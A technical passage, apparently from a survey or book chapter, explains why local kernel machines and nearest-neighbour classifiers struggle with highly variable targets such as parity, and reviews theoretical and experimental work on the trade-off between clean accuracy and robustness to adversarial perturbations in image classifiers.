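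As in the nearest-neighbour guarantee, d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, not the number of pixels. Bengio and colleagues also stressed that dimension matters less than how much the target function varies, since a smooth function of many variables can be easy to learn. An SVM might do better than simple averaging because training fits its weights to the labels, so Bengio and colleagues looked for limits that hold for any choice of weights.

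### Sign changes along a line

One limit comes from a theorem Schmitt proved in 2002. If a function of one variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of k Gaussians with the same bandwidth, and at least one of the weights is nonzero, then the function equals zero at no more than 2k points.

Bengio and colleagues extended this to many dimensions by considering the score along a straight line. Along that line, a Gaussian centred elsewhere has the same shape as one centred at the nearest point on the line, but is lower. The score of a machine with k Gaussians is therefore a constant plus at most k one-variable Gaussians along the line. If a line crosses the decision boundary m times and is not contained in it, the machine needs at least m/2 Gaussians.

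One example is a boundary shaped like a sine wave, which a straight line crosses 19 times. A Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 10 Gaussians to reproduce this boundary, and more for each period added to the wave, even though the formula for the wave stays the same length.

This result applies only to an exact copy of the boundary, and a rough copy may be good enough. If most of the data lie far from the wave, a straight boundary made from two Gaussians will label nearly all of them correctly. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux dealt with this in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* by counting only the sign changes that a classifier must have to reach a given error. The number of Gaussians needed also rises only in proportion to the number of crossings, so this result alone does not imply exponential growth.

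### The parity theorem

Exponential growth does appear with the parity function, which takes d bits and returns +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. The 2ᵈ possible inputs are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Flipping any bit changes the label, so all d nearest neighbours of a corner have the opposite label.

Bengio and colleagues proved the following. Let a classifier's score be a constant plus a weighted sum of Gaussians that all have the same bandwidth and all sit on corners of the cube. If the score has the right sign at every corner, at least 2^(d−1) of the weights are nonzero. The proof has two steps:

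1. Without the constant, the weight at every corner must have the same sign as that corner's parity. This is easy to see for one bit, where two Gaussians with weights of the same sign would give both corners the same label. It carries over to more bits because, on any face of the cube, the Gaussians from the opposite face act as weaker copies of those on the face itself.
2. At the corners, the constant has the same effect as adding one equal Gaussian to each of them. If two corners of opposite parity both had zero weight, this replacement would give them equal weights, which contradicts step 1. All the corners with zero weight therefore have the same parity, and only half of the corners do.

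The bound is exact, since a negative constant and one positive Gaussian on each even corner solve the problem. An SVM centres its Gaussians on training examples, so it can compute 20-bit parity without error only if its training set contains at least half of all possible inputs.

Bengio and colleagues trained a narrow Gaussian SVM on only 4,000 of the 32,768 inputs of 15-bit parity, and it mislabelled 90% of the 20,000 other inputs they tested. Most test inputs were one bit away from a training example, and the SVM gave them that example's label, which is always wrong because changing one bit changes the parity. Reversing its answers would work here only because the training examples are so dense that most test inputs have one this close. The error on new inputs was at least 50% in all their parity experiments.

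The theorem holds only if the Gaussians are centred on corners of the cube. If they can be centred anywhere, d + 1 are enough. They are placed at equal intervals along the cube's main diagonal, from the corner with all zeros to the corner with all ones, with alternating signs and a small bandwidth. A corner with j ones is nearest to the centre j steps along the diagonal, and the Gaussian there determines its label. An RBF network that learned its centres could in principle find this solution. The large number of Gaussians therefore comes from using examples as centres, not from the Gaussian itself.

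| Bits | Possible inputs | Gaussians needed on corners | Gaussians sufficient anywhere | XOR gates sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 11 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 21 | 19 |

The last column comes from *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007), which describes how a circuit can compute parity by using the same part many times. The part is an XOR gate, which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can build it from two units, as r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. One layer of gates combines the bits in pairs, the next combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single bit is left. For 20 bits this takes 19 gates in five levels, or 38 units. A network that works step by step needs only one gate, which it applies to each bit in turn.

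This circuit gives the right answer for all million inputs, though each part handles at most two bits. The parity theorem rules out a small solution for kernel machines with examples as centres. The circuit shows that networks have a small solution, but not that gradient descent would find it from examples.

### Why changing the bandwidth does not help

Raising the bandwidth σ, which might seem to make an SVM less local, can leave it unable to follow a target that changes often. Bengio and colleagues showed that the SVM's boundary becomes almost flat across the data when σ is large compared with the data's spread.

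With a small σ, only nearby examples affect the direction of the boundary. The gradient of the score at x is a weighted sum of the vectors from x to the training examples, and distant examples have negligible weight. Suppose a hundred independent directions matter for the label but only five examples are close enough to affect the gradient. The direction perpendicular to the boundary must be a combination of the vectors to those five examples, whatever the true boundary looks like.

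From this they argued that a machine needs examples in every region small enough for the boundary within it to be smooth. Covering a d-dimensional region of radius R with balls of radius r can take about (R/r)ᵈ balls. If R is three times r and d is 20, that is about 3.5 billion balls. They offered this general claim as a conjecture with a supporting argument, so it is less certain than the two theorems.

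Far from all the examples, a Gaussian machine's score approaches the constant b, and the label no longer depends on the input unless b is zero, in which case the machine mostly behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule. This fading with distance kept the shallow RBF network from making confident mistakes on random noise, but it also makes a local machine's score uninformative when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar position.

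### Kernel machines as template matchers

Parity is an artificial problem, and natural images may vary much less from one point to the next. Bengio and LeCun extended the case to images by describing a kernel machine as a network with two layers. The first layer measures how well the input matches each training example, which serves as a template. The second computes a weighted sum of the matches. Training uses the labels only to set those weights, so it never changes what counts as a match. They concluded that machines with local kernels are "little more than template matchers".

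Template matching requires many more templates when several things vary independently. Suppose a 5-by-5 pattern can appear at any of 10,000 positions in a blank image of a million pixels. A template matcher stores 10,000 whole images and needs about 10 billion operations to compare an input with all of them. A detector applied to the 25 pixels at each position needs 250,000. If a second pattern can also appear at any of these positions, the template matcher needs 100 million templates, one for every pair of positions, but adding a second detector only doubles the number of detector operations.

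Bengio and LeCun also pointed out that a capital U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with a slightly shifted copy of itself. For example, a U might have two stems, each 14 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with eight blank columns between them and an 8-pixel bar joining them at the bottom. Adding a second bar across the top turns it into an O and changes 8 pixels, so the ℓ2 distance between the letters is √8, or about 2.8. Moving the U one pixel to the right changes 54 pixels, a distance of about 7.3.

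If the training set contains this U in its original position and the O one pixel to the right, the nearest-neighbour rule will mislabel the shifted U, as it did the 7 that was shifted sideways. Enlarging the ball around the stored U in which every input gets the same label does not make the rule generalise, because any ball in pixel distance large enough to hold the shifted U also holds the O in the original position.

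Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy accepted this limitation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, although they favoured RBF units for their robustness. They noted that these units generalise poorly because they are not invariant to any significant transformation. They described the choice of unit as a trade-off between precision (the share of a unit's responses that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant inputs to which it responds). An RBF unit responds only near its centre, so it has high precision but misses most other members of the class. A linear unit has high recall because it responds to everything far enough in one direction, including inputs unlike any it was trained on.

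Bengio and LeCun tested the argument on NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Half the toys appeared only in the test set, so a classifier had to recognise new objects. In the plain version, each toy sits in the middle of a uniform background. In the cluttered version, the toys vary slightly in position, size, angle, brightness and contrast, other objects surround them, and a sixth category contains only background.

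| Test set | Error of Gaussian SVM | Error of convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.4% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| NORB, plain background | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| NORB, cluttered background | 43.3% | 7.2% |

The SVM's disadvantage grows as the images become messier. The toys in the cluttered set move by at most 3 pixels in each direction, so position alone may not explain the sharp drop in accuracy. Bengio and LeCun attribute much of the drop to the background, which fills most of each image and dominates the distances between images. The SVM could not ignore the background, even with 291,600 training pairs.

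The comparison is uneven because a convolutional network is designed to allow for patterns changing position, while the SVM received raw pixels. It therefore does not show how much of the gain came from training the features and how much from the network's design. But when Bengio and LeCun fed the trained network's features to a Gaussian SVM, the error on the cluttered set fell to 5.9%, which shows that the fault lay in measuring distance between raw pixels rather than in the SVM's final comparison with examples.

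### Kernels that compare patches

Defenders of kernel machines can accept all of this and still blame the choice of kernel rather than the method. The formula for a kernel machine doesn't require comparing whole images pixel by pixel. In Bengio and LeCun's survey, a nearest-neighbour method that used elastic matching and hand-designed descriptions of shape had an error rate of only 0.63% on MNIST.

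*Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) studies kernels that compare small patches of two inputs. The local kernel averages the similarity between patches in the same position. The convolutional kernel averages the similarity between patches over all pairs of positions, so a U that moves sideways keeps its similarity to the stored U.

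They generated artificial targets by adding up random functions that each depend on a single patch, and calculated how quickly the error falls as the number of training examples P grows. The error is proportional to P^(−β), with

β = α/s

where s is the number of input values in the kernel's patches and α measures how smooth the target is. The formula requires that the target's patches are no larger than the kernel's and that the target is not too smooth for the kernel. The size of the whole input does not appear in it. With α = 1 and patches of 3 by 3 pixels, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much data. A kernel that compares all 784 pixels of a digit at once would need 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much.

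The local and convolutional kernels gave the same β. They therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality because they use small patches, and ignoring position can reduce the data needed by at most a constant factor. Favero and colleagues derived the formula using methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but numerical experiments agreed with it, and they proved a similar result under an extra assumption.

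The result depends on the target being a sum of separate contributions from patches, which parity is not. If two bits never fall in the same patch, no sum of patch functions has the right sign for all four combinations of those bits. Patch kernels work when the designer has correctly guessed which parts of the input interact.

Kernels with the right structure come fairly close to the accuracy of deep networks on small photographs, but do not match it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, reported 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training a network. They used a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network and prepared the images with filters taken from random patches. Ordinary deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 reach about 95%, and large ones first trained on other images exceed 99%.

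### Recursive Feature Machines

A different reply is to learn the measure of similarity from the data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the Recursive Feature Machine, or RFM, which replaces ordinary distance with

‖x − z‖²_M = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

Here M is a matrix that says how much each direction of the input counts. Their kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), called the Laplace kernel, where γ plays the part of an inverse bandwidth. Training alternates between fitting the machine and updating M:

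1. Set M to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
2. Fit the weights of the kernel machine to the training labels.
3. Compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) of the fitted score at each training example, and replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples.
4. Return to step 2 with the new M, for a few rounds.

The matrix in step 3 is the average gradient outer product. Each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope of the score with respect to one input value, so a value that hardly affects the score gets an entry near zero. The other entries show which values affect the score together. Later versions differ in detail. For example, *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) also gives a form with the Gaussian kernel and raises the matrix to a power, usually ½, at each update.

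Suppose each input has two values, and only the first affects the label. After the first fit, the mean squared slopes are 4 and 0.04, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. Example A differs from the input by 3 in the second value, and example B differs from it by 1 in the first. Before the update, A was further from the input than B. After it, A is at distance 0.6 and B is at distance 2. The machine now correctly treats A as the closer match, because A differs from the input only in a value that doesn't affect the label.

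Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed this update because they believe neural networks learn features in much the same way. In networks trained to recognise attributes of faces, such as a smile or a necktie, the corresponding matrix computed from the first layer's weights had a correlation above 0.97 with the average gradient outer product. On 12 such tasks, the most important direction learned by an RFM had a correlation above 0.99 with the network's.

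In another of their experiments, they trained an RFM to tell aeroplanes from trucks using 553 photographs, each with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. Test accuracy was 55.8% with ordinary distance and reached 100% after several updates, because M had come to emphasise the pixels of the star. The star was the best predictor in the data, but someone who recoloured it could presumably change the predicted label.

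### Accuracy on tables and images

RFMs have done best on tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements or categories. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared them with other methods on 121 classification tasks with an average of 29 input values.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel with ordinary distance | 83.76% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Gaussian SVM | 81.81% |
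| Neural network | 79.37% |

An RFM without step 3 is the Laplace kernel in the second row, so learning the distance added 1.6 percentage points. The Laplace kernel beat the Gaussian SVM by slightly more, about 2 points, and both fixed kernels beat the neural network. On tasks of this size, comparing inputs with examples already works without feature learning, and feature learning improves the results.

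*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to larger tables. The program splits the data into groups along the directions that matter most for prediction, then trains a separate RFM on each group, so each can have its own measure of similarity. On the TALENT benchmark of 300 datasets, it had the lowest error of 32 methods across the 100 regression tasks, which involve predicting a number instead of a label, and ranked third on the 200 classification tasks. The competitors included boosted decision trees, long the usual choice for tables, and TabPFN-v2, a large network pre-trained for tabular data. The developers ran the comparison themselves, but others had assembled the benchmark.

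*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) still describes RFMs as state of the art on tabular data, but it cites the original work for this, not a new comparison. The paper studies a modified RFM meant to narrow a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, so the basic method still trails neural networks on some tasks.

There is less evidence on images. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) states that RFMs close the gap with networks on "certain vision tasks". *On the kernel learning problem* (Li and Ruan, 2025) describes a related method that learns a linear transformation of the input together with the kernel machine. On photographs of house numbers, it raised accuracy from 80% to up to 89%, about the same as a two-layer network. Two-layer networks are a modest standard for images, since the best networks have many layers and use convolution.

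A linear transformation cannot solve the problem of the shifted U. If a weighted sum of pixels stays the same wherever a single black pixel moves in an image, it must give every pixel the same weight, so it measures only the total amount of ink. A matrix M that ignored every shift would therefore also ignore shape. M does not help with full parity either. If the training set contains every corner of the cube, all bits matter equally and the off-diagonal entries cancel out, so M only rescales all distances by the same factor. This is equivalent to changing the bandwidth, so the parity theorem still applies.

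Stacking several learned transformations would remove this restriction. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a method that stacks them, called Deep RFM. At each layer, it fits a kernel machine, transforms the data with the average gradient outer product, and applies a fixed random nonlinear function. It has the layered structure of a deep network but learns without backpropagation.

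### Whether the reply saves local similarity

An RFM still labels an input by comparing it with stored examples, so Bengio and LeCun's argument does not apply to all kernel machines. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) describes an RFM as a standard kernel applied to data transformed by a learned linear map. In this description, the kernel is as local as before, but it measures distance in the transformed space, and the improvement over an ordinary kernel comes from that change.

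Bengio and LeCun had anticipated this answer. They objected to kernels fixed in advance, and they counted learning a transformation before applying an SVM as learning the kernel. Anyone who gives this answer therefore accepts their main point for images. The successful image kernels still compare examples as the last step, but they replace similarity between pixels with a measure that is either learned or designed around how images are structured. For many tabular datasets, the original similarity measure was already nearly good enough.

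This matters for robustness because the guarantees for kernel machines depend on distance in the input space. With a Gaussian kernel and a learned M, the bound on how fast the score can change becomes ‖f‖√λ/σ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. If M stretches one direction tenfold, the guaranteed radius shrinks tenfold unless the norm ‖f‖ falls to compensate. The norm may well fall, since a better measure of similarity makes the labels easier to fit, so we can't tell from the bound alone whether RFMs are easier to attack than ordinary kernel machines.

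## The case that the data force a trade-off

Some researchers believe that ordinary datasets contain many signals that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse, like the colour of the star in the photographs of aeroplanes and trucks. If so, any classifier, whether similarity-based or a deep network, must either use these signals and be vulnerable to attack or ignore them and lose accuracy.

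### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which this conflict is provable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

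Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. The first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature is right only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 weak features has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature. Their average then has mean −0.1y, and its sign is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same budget is far too small to turn x₁ from +1 into −1.

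Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the perturbation budget is at least 2η, any classifier's robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times its clean error rate. This factor is 19 when p = 0.95.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The bound holds because the attack makes the weak features of a +1 input indistinguishable from those of an ordinary −1 input. Only the first feature, x₁, then distinguishes the two, and it is sometimes wrong. Inputs with weak features typical of −1 and x₁ = +1 make up 5% of ordinary −1 inputs and 95% of attacked +1 inputs. When the classifier answers +1 to such an input, it is right if the input was attacked and wrong if it was not. On these inputs, its rate of correct answers under attack is therefore at most 19 times its rate of errors on ordinary inputs. When x₁ = −1, the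 ratio is lower.

More training data would not help, because the theorem covers even a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. A wide margin does not help either. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a linear soft-margin SVM trained on unlimited data has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% when η is at least 4/√d (0.133 for 900 features). Adversarial training makes the same SVM rely on x₁, so its clean and robust accuracy are both p.

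The result depends on x₁ being the only robust feature and sometimes being wrong. If p were 1, or if the inputs contained several more features like x₁, a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore states the trade-off as a theorem about some distributions, not all. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that standard image datasets do not force the trade-off, because images with different labels lie far apart.

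*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a different objection, that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. After a typical attack in the 900-feature problem, the weak features favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one, while x₁ favours the original class by at most 19 to one. Someone who knew the distribution exactly would also change their answer, so it is debatable whether the classifier has made a mistake.

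One objection is that people still see the original object in an attacked photograph, so its label has not changed. The photograph must then contain a robust signal that is nearly always right, and the model has no such signal. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that networks may rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

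Their experiments on real images fit the model fairly well. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. A conventionally trained linear classifier on MNIST gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

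### Fragile features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such signals in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. The average of the 900 weak features is useful but not robustly useful.

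Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until a conventionally trained network labels it a cat.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat". A person sees a mislabelled dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of such photographs, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

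In one version they chose each target at random. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog became a "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
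| Altered photographs, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because a network that recognised dogs by their visible shape would have called every dog in the test set a cat. The new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, since Ilyas and colleagues cite a later analysis showing that a small part of its accuracy can come from robust features.

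They also built a training set that contained mainly robust features. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good robust accuracy. When they used a conventionally trained network to build the images instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. But the experiment still relied on adversarial training to select the robust features, so it does not offer a way to avoid adversarial training.

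Recent work supports parts of this account and limits others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests this is because every feature an attacker can flip adds to the training loss. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples do not directly use non-robust features, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes non-robust features that mislead conventionally trained models on unaltered photographs. Dropping those features should not reduce accuracy and might improve it.

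The relabelling experiment shows that networks use fragile features, but not that a classifier must use them to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a problem in which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### What a fixed distance does with fragile features

A classifier with a fixed distance cannot learn which features to favour. If this makes it ignore fragile features, ignoring them would explain why similarity-based classifiers are more robust but less accurate. Whether it ignores them depends on how the features are spread over the input.

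Suppose each input consists of two measurements. The first has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has mean +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The best possible classifier relies mostly on the second measurement because it contains so little noise. A template classifier that stores the two class means and uses ordinary distance relies mostly on the first, because the templates differ by 2 there and by only 0.2 in the second. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 affects them very differently:

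| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible on clean inputs | 99.97% | 0.2% |
| Templates with ordinary distance | 84% | 79% |

Here the explanation works. Ordinary distance plays down the fragile measurement, so the template classifier gives up accuracy and gains robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this kind with two normally distributed classes. The best classifier measures differences relative to the noise in each direction, while an ℓ2 attacker is limited by ordinary distance. They showed that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between these two distances. Adversarial training blends the two, moving closer to ordinary distance as the allowed perturbation grows. A template classifier with a fixed ℓ2 distance uses ordinary distance alone. A learned distance such as the RFM's can move away from ordinary distance by scaling up the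 second measurement.

The explanation fails on the problem with 900 weak features. The class means differ by 1.8 in the strong feature and by 0.2 in each weak one, so the strong feature contributes 3.2 to the squared distance between them and the weak ones contribute 900 × 0.04 = 36. More than 90% of that squared distance comes from features the attacker can reverse. A template classifier that stores these means has 99.9% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is about 0.3% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

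Storing one randomly chosen example per class is worse. Noise outweighs the difference between the classes, and clean accuracy falls to about 65%. The attack still succeeds almost every time, because the attacker can also exploit the noise in the stored examples.

Ordinary distance therefore gives little weight to a fragile signal confined to a few low-contrast directions, but not to one spread thinly over many pixels. Photographs may well contain both. In the 2014 MNIST experiment, some of the digits that fooled a maxout network also fooled the shallow RBF network, which suggests that both used some of the same fragile patterns. Training a kernel machine on the relabelled photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used to train neural networks would test this more directly.

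### Nearest neighbours where labels are uncertain

Nearest-neighbour classifiers can lose their robustness even without fragile features if the labels are uncertain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k closest stored examples. They considered an input x where both labels are possible, and assumed that the data have a continuous density and that the probability of each label varies smoothly near x. They proved that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted label shrinks to zero.

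Suppose that labels in some region are random, with 90% of examples in class A and 10% in class B, and that k is 5. The vote goes to B when at least three of the five neighbours belong to B, which happens in about 0.9% of neighbourhoods. Clean accuracy is therefore 89.3%, close to the 90% of the best possible classifier. But an attacker can search for a neighbourhood where the vote goes to B. If 1,000 separate neighbourhoods lie within the attacker's budget, about nine should vote for B, and the chance that none does is about 0.02%. More training data puts more neighbourhoods within reach, so the attack becomes easier.

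The theorem depends on the labels being uncertain. Where only one label is possible, Wang and colleagues proved that the k-nearest-neighbour rule is both accurate and robust away from the class boundary, given enough data. People rarely disagree about handwritten digits, so the theorem has little bearing on MNIST. It matters more for problems such as one of their test cases, estimating the age of an abalone (a kind of shellfish) from seven physical measurements.

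Using more neighbours restores the robustness. If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples and d the number of input values, the rule becomes as robust as the best possible clean classifier. With so many neighbours, the vote is close to the true class proportions everywhere at once, so an attacker can't find a neighbourhood where the vote is misleading by chance. Wang and colleagues proved that this growth is sufficient but left open whether it is necessary. For MNIST, with 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, the formula gives about 23,000 neighbours before any constant factor. A vote that large would be useless because MNIST has only about 6,000 training examples of each digit.

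They therefore proposed cleaning the training set instead. Their method keeps the examples whose labels agree with a clear local majority, and removes others until no two examples with opposite labels lie within a chosen distance of each other. The standard nearest-neighbour rule is then applied to the remaining examples. Against direct attacks, this did better than the standard rule without cleaning on the abalone data and on a two-dimensional artificial problem. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones.

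### The extra examples that robustness can require

A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose means are θ and −θ. Each of the d coordinates of θ is about 1 in size, with noise of standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). One training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy under a small constant ℓ∞ budget ε, the number of examples has to grow roughly as ε²√d.

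The learner uses its training example as an estimate of θ. For each new input, it multiplies the estimate and the input coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The noise in the estimate and the noise in the input are independent, so they mostly cancel in a sum over many coordinates. An attacker prevents this cancellation by pushing every coordinate in the direction that the estimate's error makes harmful. Averaging n examples reduces the error in each coordinate to about σ/√n. The attack stops working once εσ/√n is small compared with 1, the size of the true mean in each coordinate, so n must be about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

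Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, expected robust accuracy is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. This limit applies to nearest neighbours and kernel machines as much as to deep networks. The factor √d is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Schmidt and colleagues considered only ℓ∞ attacks, but *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that others have since extended the result to other norms.

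This result depends on the noise being Gaussian. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Replacing each coordinate of an attacked input with its sign removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. A linear classifier without this step still needs many more examples.

MNIST resembles the second model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robust accuracy, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks of 2018 also did better on MNIST, where robust accuracy reached about 90%. On CIFAR-10, a network classified almost the whole training set correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Evidence of robustness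 from MNIST, including most of the evidence for distance-based units, may therefore partly reflect how easy its pixels are to defend.

### The extra parameters that robustness can require

Robustness can also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with q adjustable parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each. They assumed that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has partly memorised the noise. They proved that its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

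√(nd/q)

if the inputs have a typical length of about 1 and we ignore logarithmic factors. Memorising n labels takes only about n parameters, but doing so with a score that changes slowly takes about nd. For MNIST, these numbers are 60,000 and 47 million.

The proof relies on a property of many high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry. When it holds, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with q parameters can represent roughly e^q noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if q is at least about nd/L².

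Bubeck and Sellke made a "highly speculative" comparison with real networks. They used an effective dimension for MNIST of between 15 and 150, rather than the 784 pixels, which put the requirement at roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment with adversarial training, robust accuracy on MNIST had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had at the time.

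Similarity-based classifiers can meet this requirement by storing their examples. To show that the bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke placed a smooth bump at every training example, with a height equal to the example's label. The function has n(d + 1) parameters, which are the coordinates and labels of the examples. It fits the data with a small Lipschitz constant if the examples lie far enough apart. However, it is zero outside the bumps, so the extra parameters make it locally consistent but don't help it generalise.

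The law depends on label noise. Without it, a small model might fit all the data smoothly, and even with it, training could avoid the bound by stopping before the model memorises any noise. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extended the law to less concentrated distributions and to training examples that depend on one another, but still required label noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* removed the isoperimetry assumption. As Peter explains, the factor d then disappears from the general bound for models with moderate weights, leaving only √(n/q).

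*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units and weights of any size, although three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, which also need about nd parameters to fit the training data and keep their labels stable.

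None of these results implies that a large model will be robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis of models that compute fixed random features of the input and train only the final weighted sum. By the analysis's measure of sensitivity, these models were not robust, no matter how many parameters they had.

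## The case that the training method causes the trade-off

Some researchers think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on common image datasets, but that standard deep training fails to find one. If so, networks lose accuracy when they become robust because of current training methods, and better methods could recover it. It is easier to prove that such a classifier exists than to explain why training doesn't find it.

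### A robust classifier for well-separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues gave an existence proof in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They assume r-separation, which means that examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. For two classes, let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of the positive class, and D₋(x) the distance to the nearest possible member of the negative class. The classifier takes the sign of

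f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r

The proof has three steps:

1. Take an input x from the positive class. Then D₊(x) is 0 and D₋(x) is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1.
2. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance t. By the triangle inequality, each of the two distances changes by at most t, so f changes by at most 2t/2r = t/r.
3. If t is less than r, the score falls by less than 1 and stays positive.

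The same steps work for the negative class with the signs reversed. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for any budget below r. The proof holds in any norm, as long as the separation and the budget are measured in the same one. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the nearest class.

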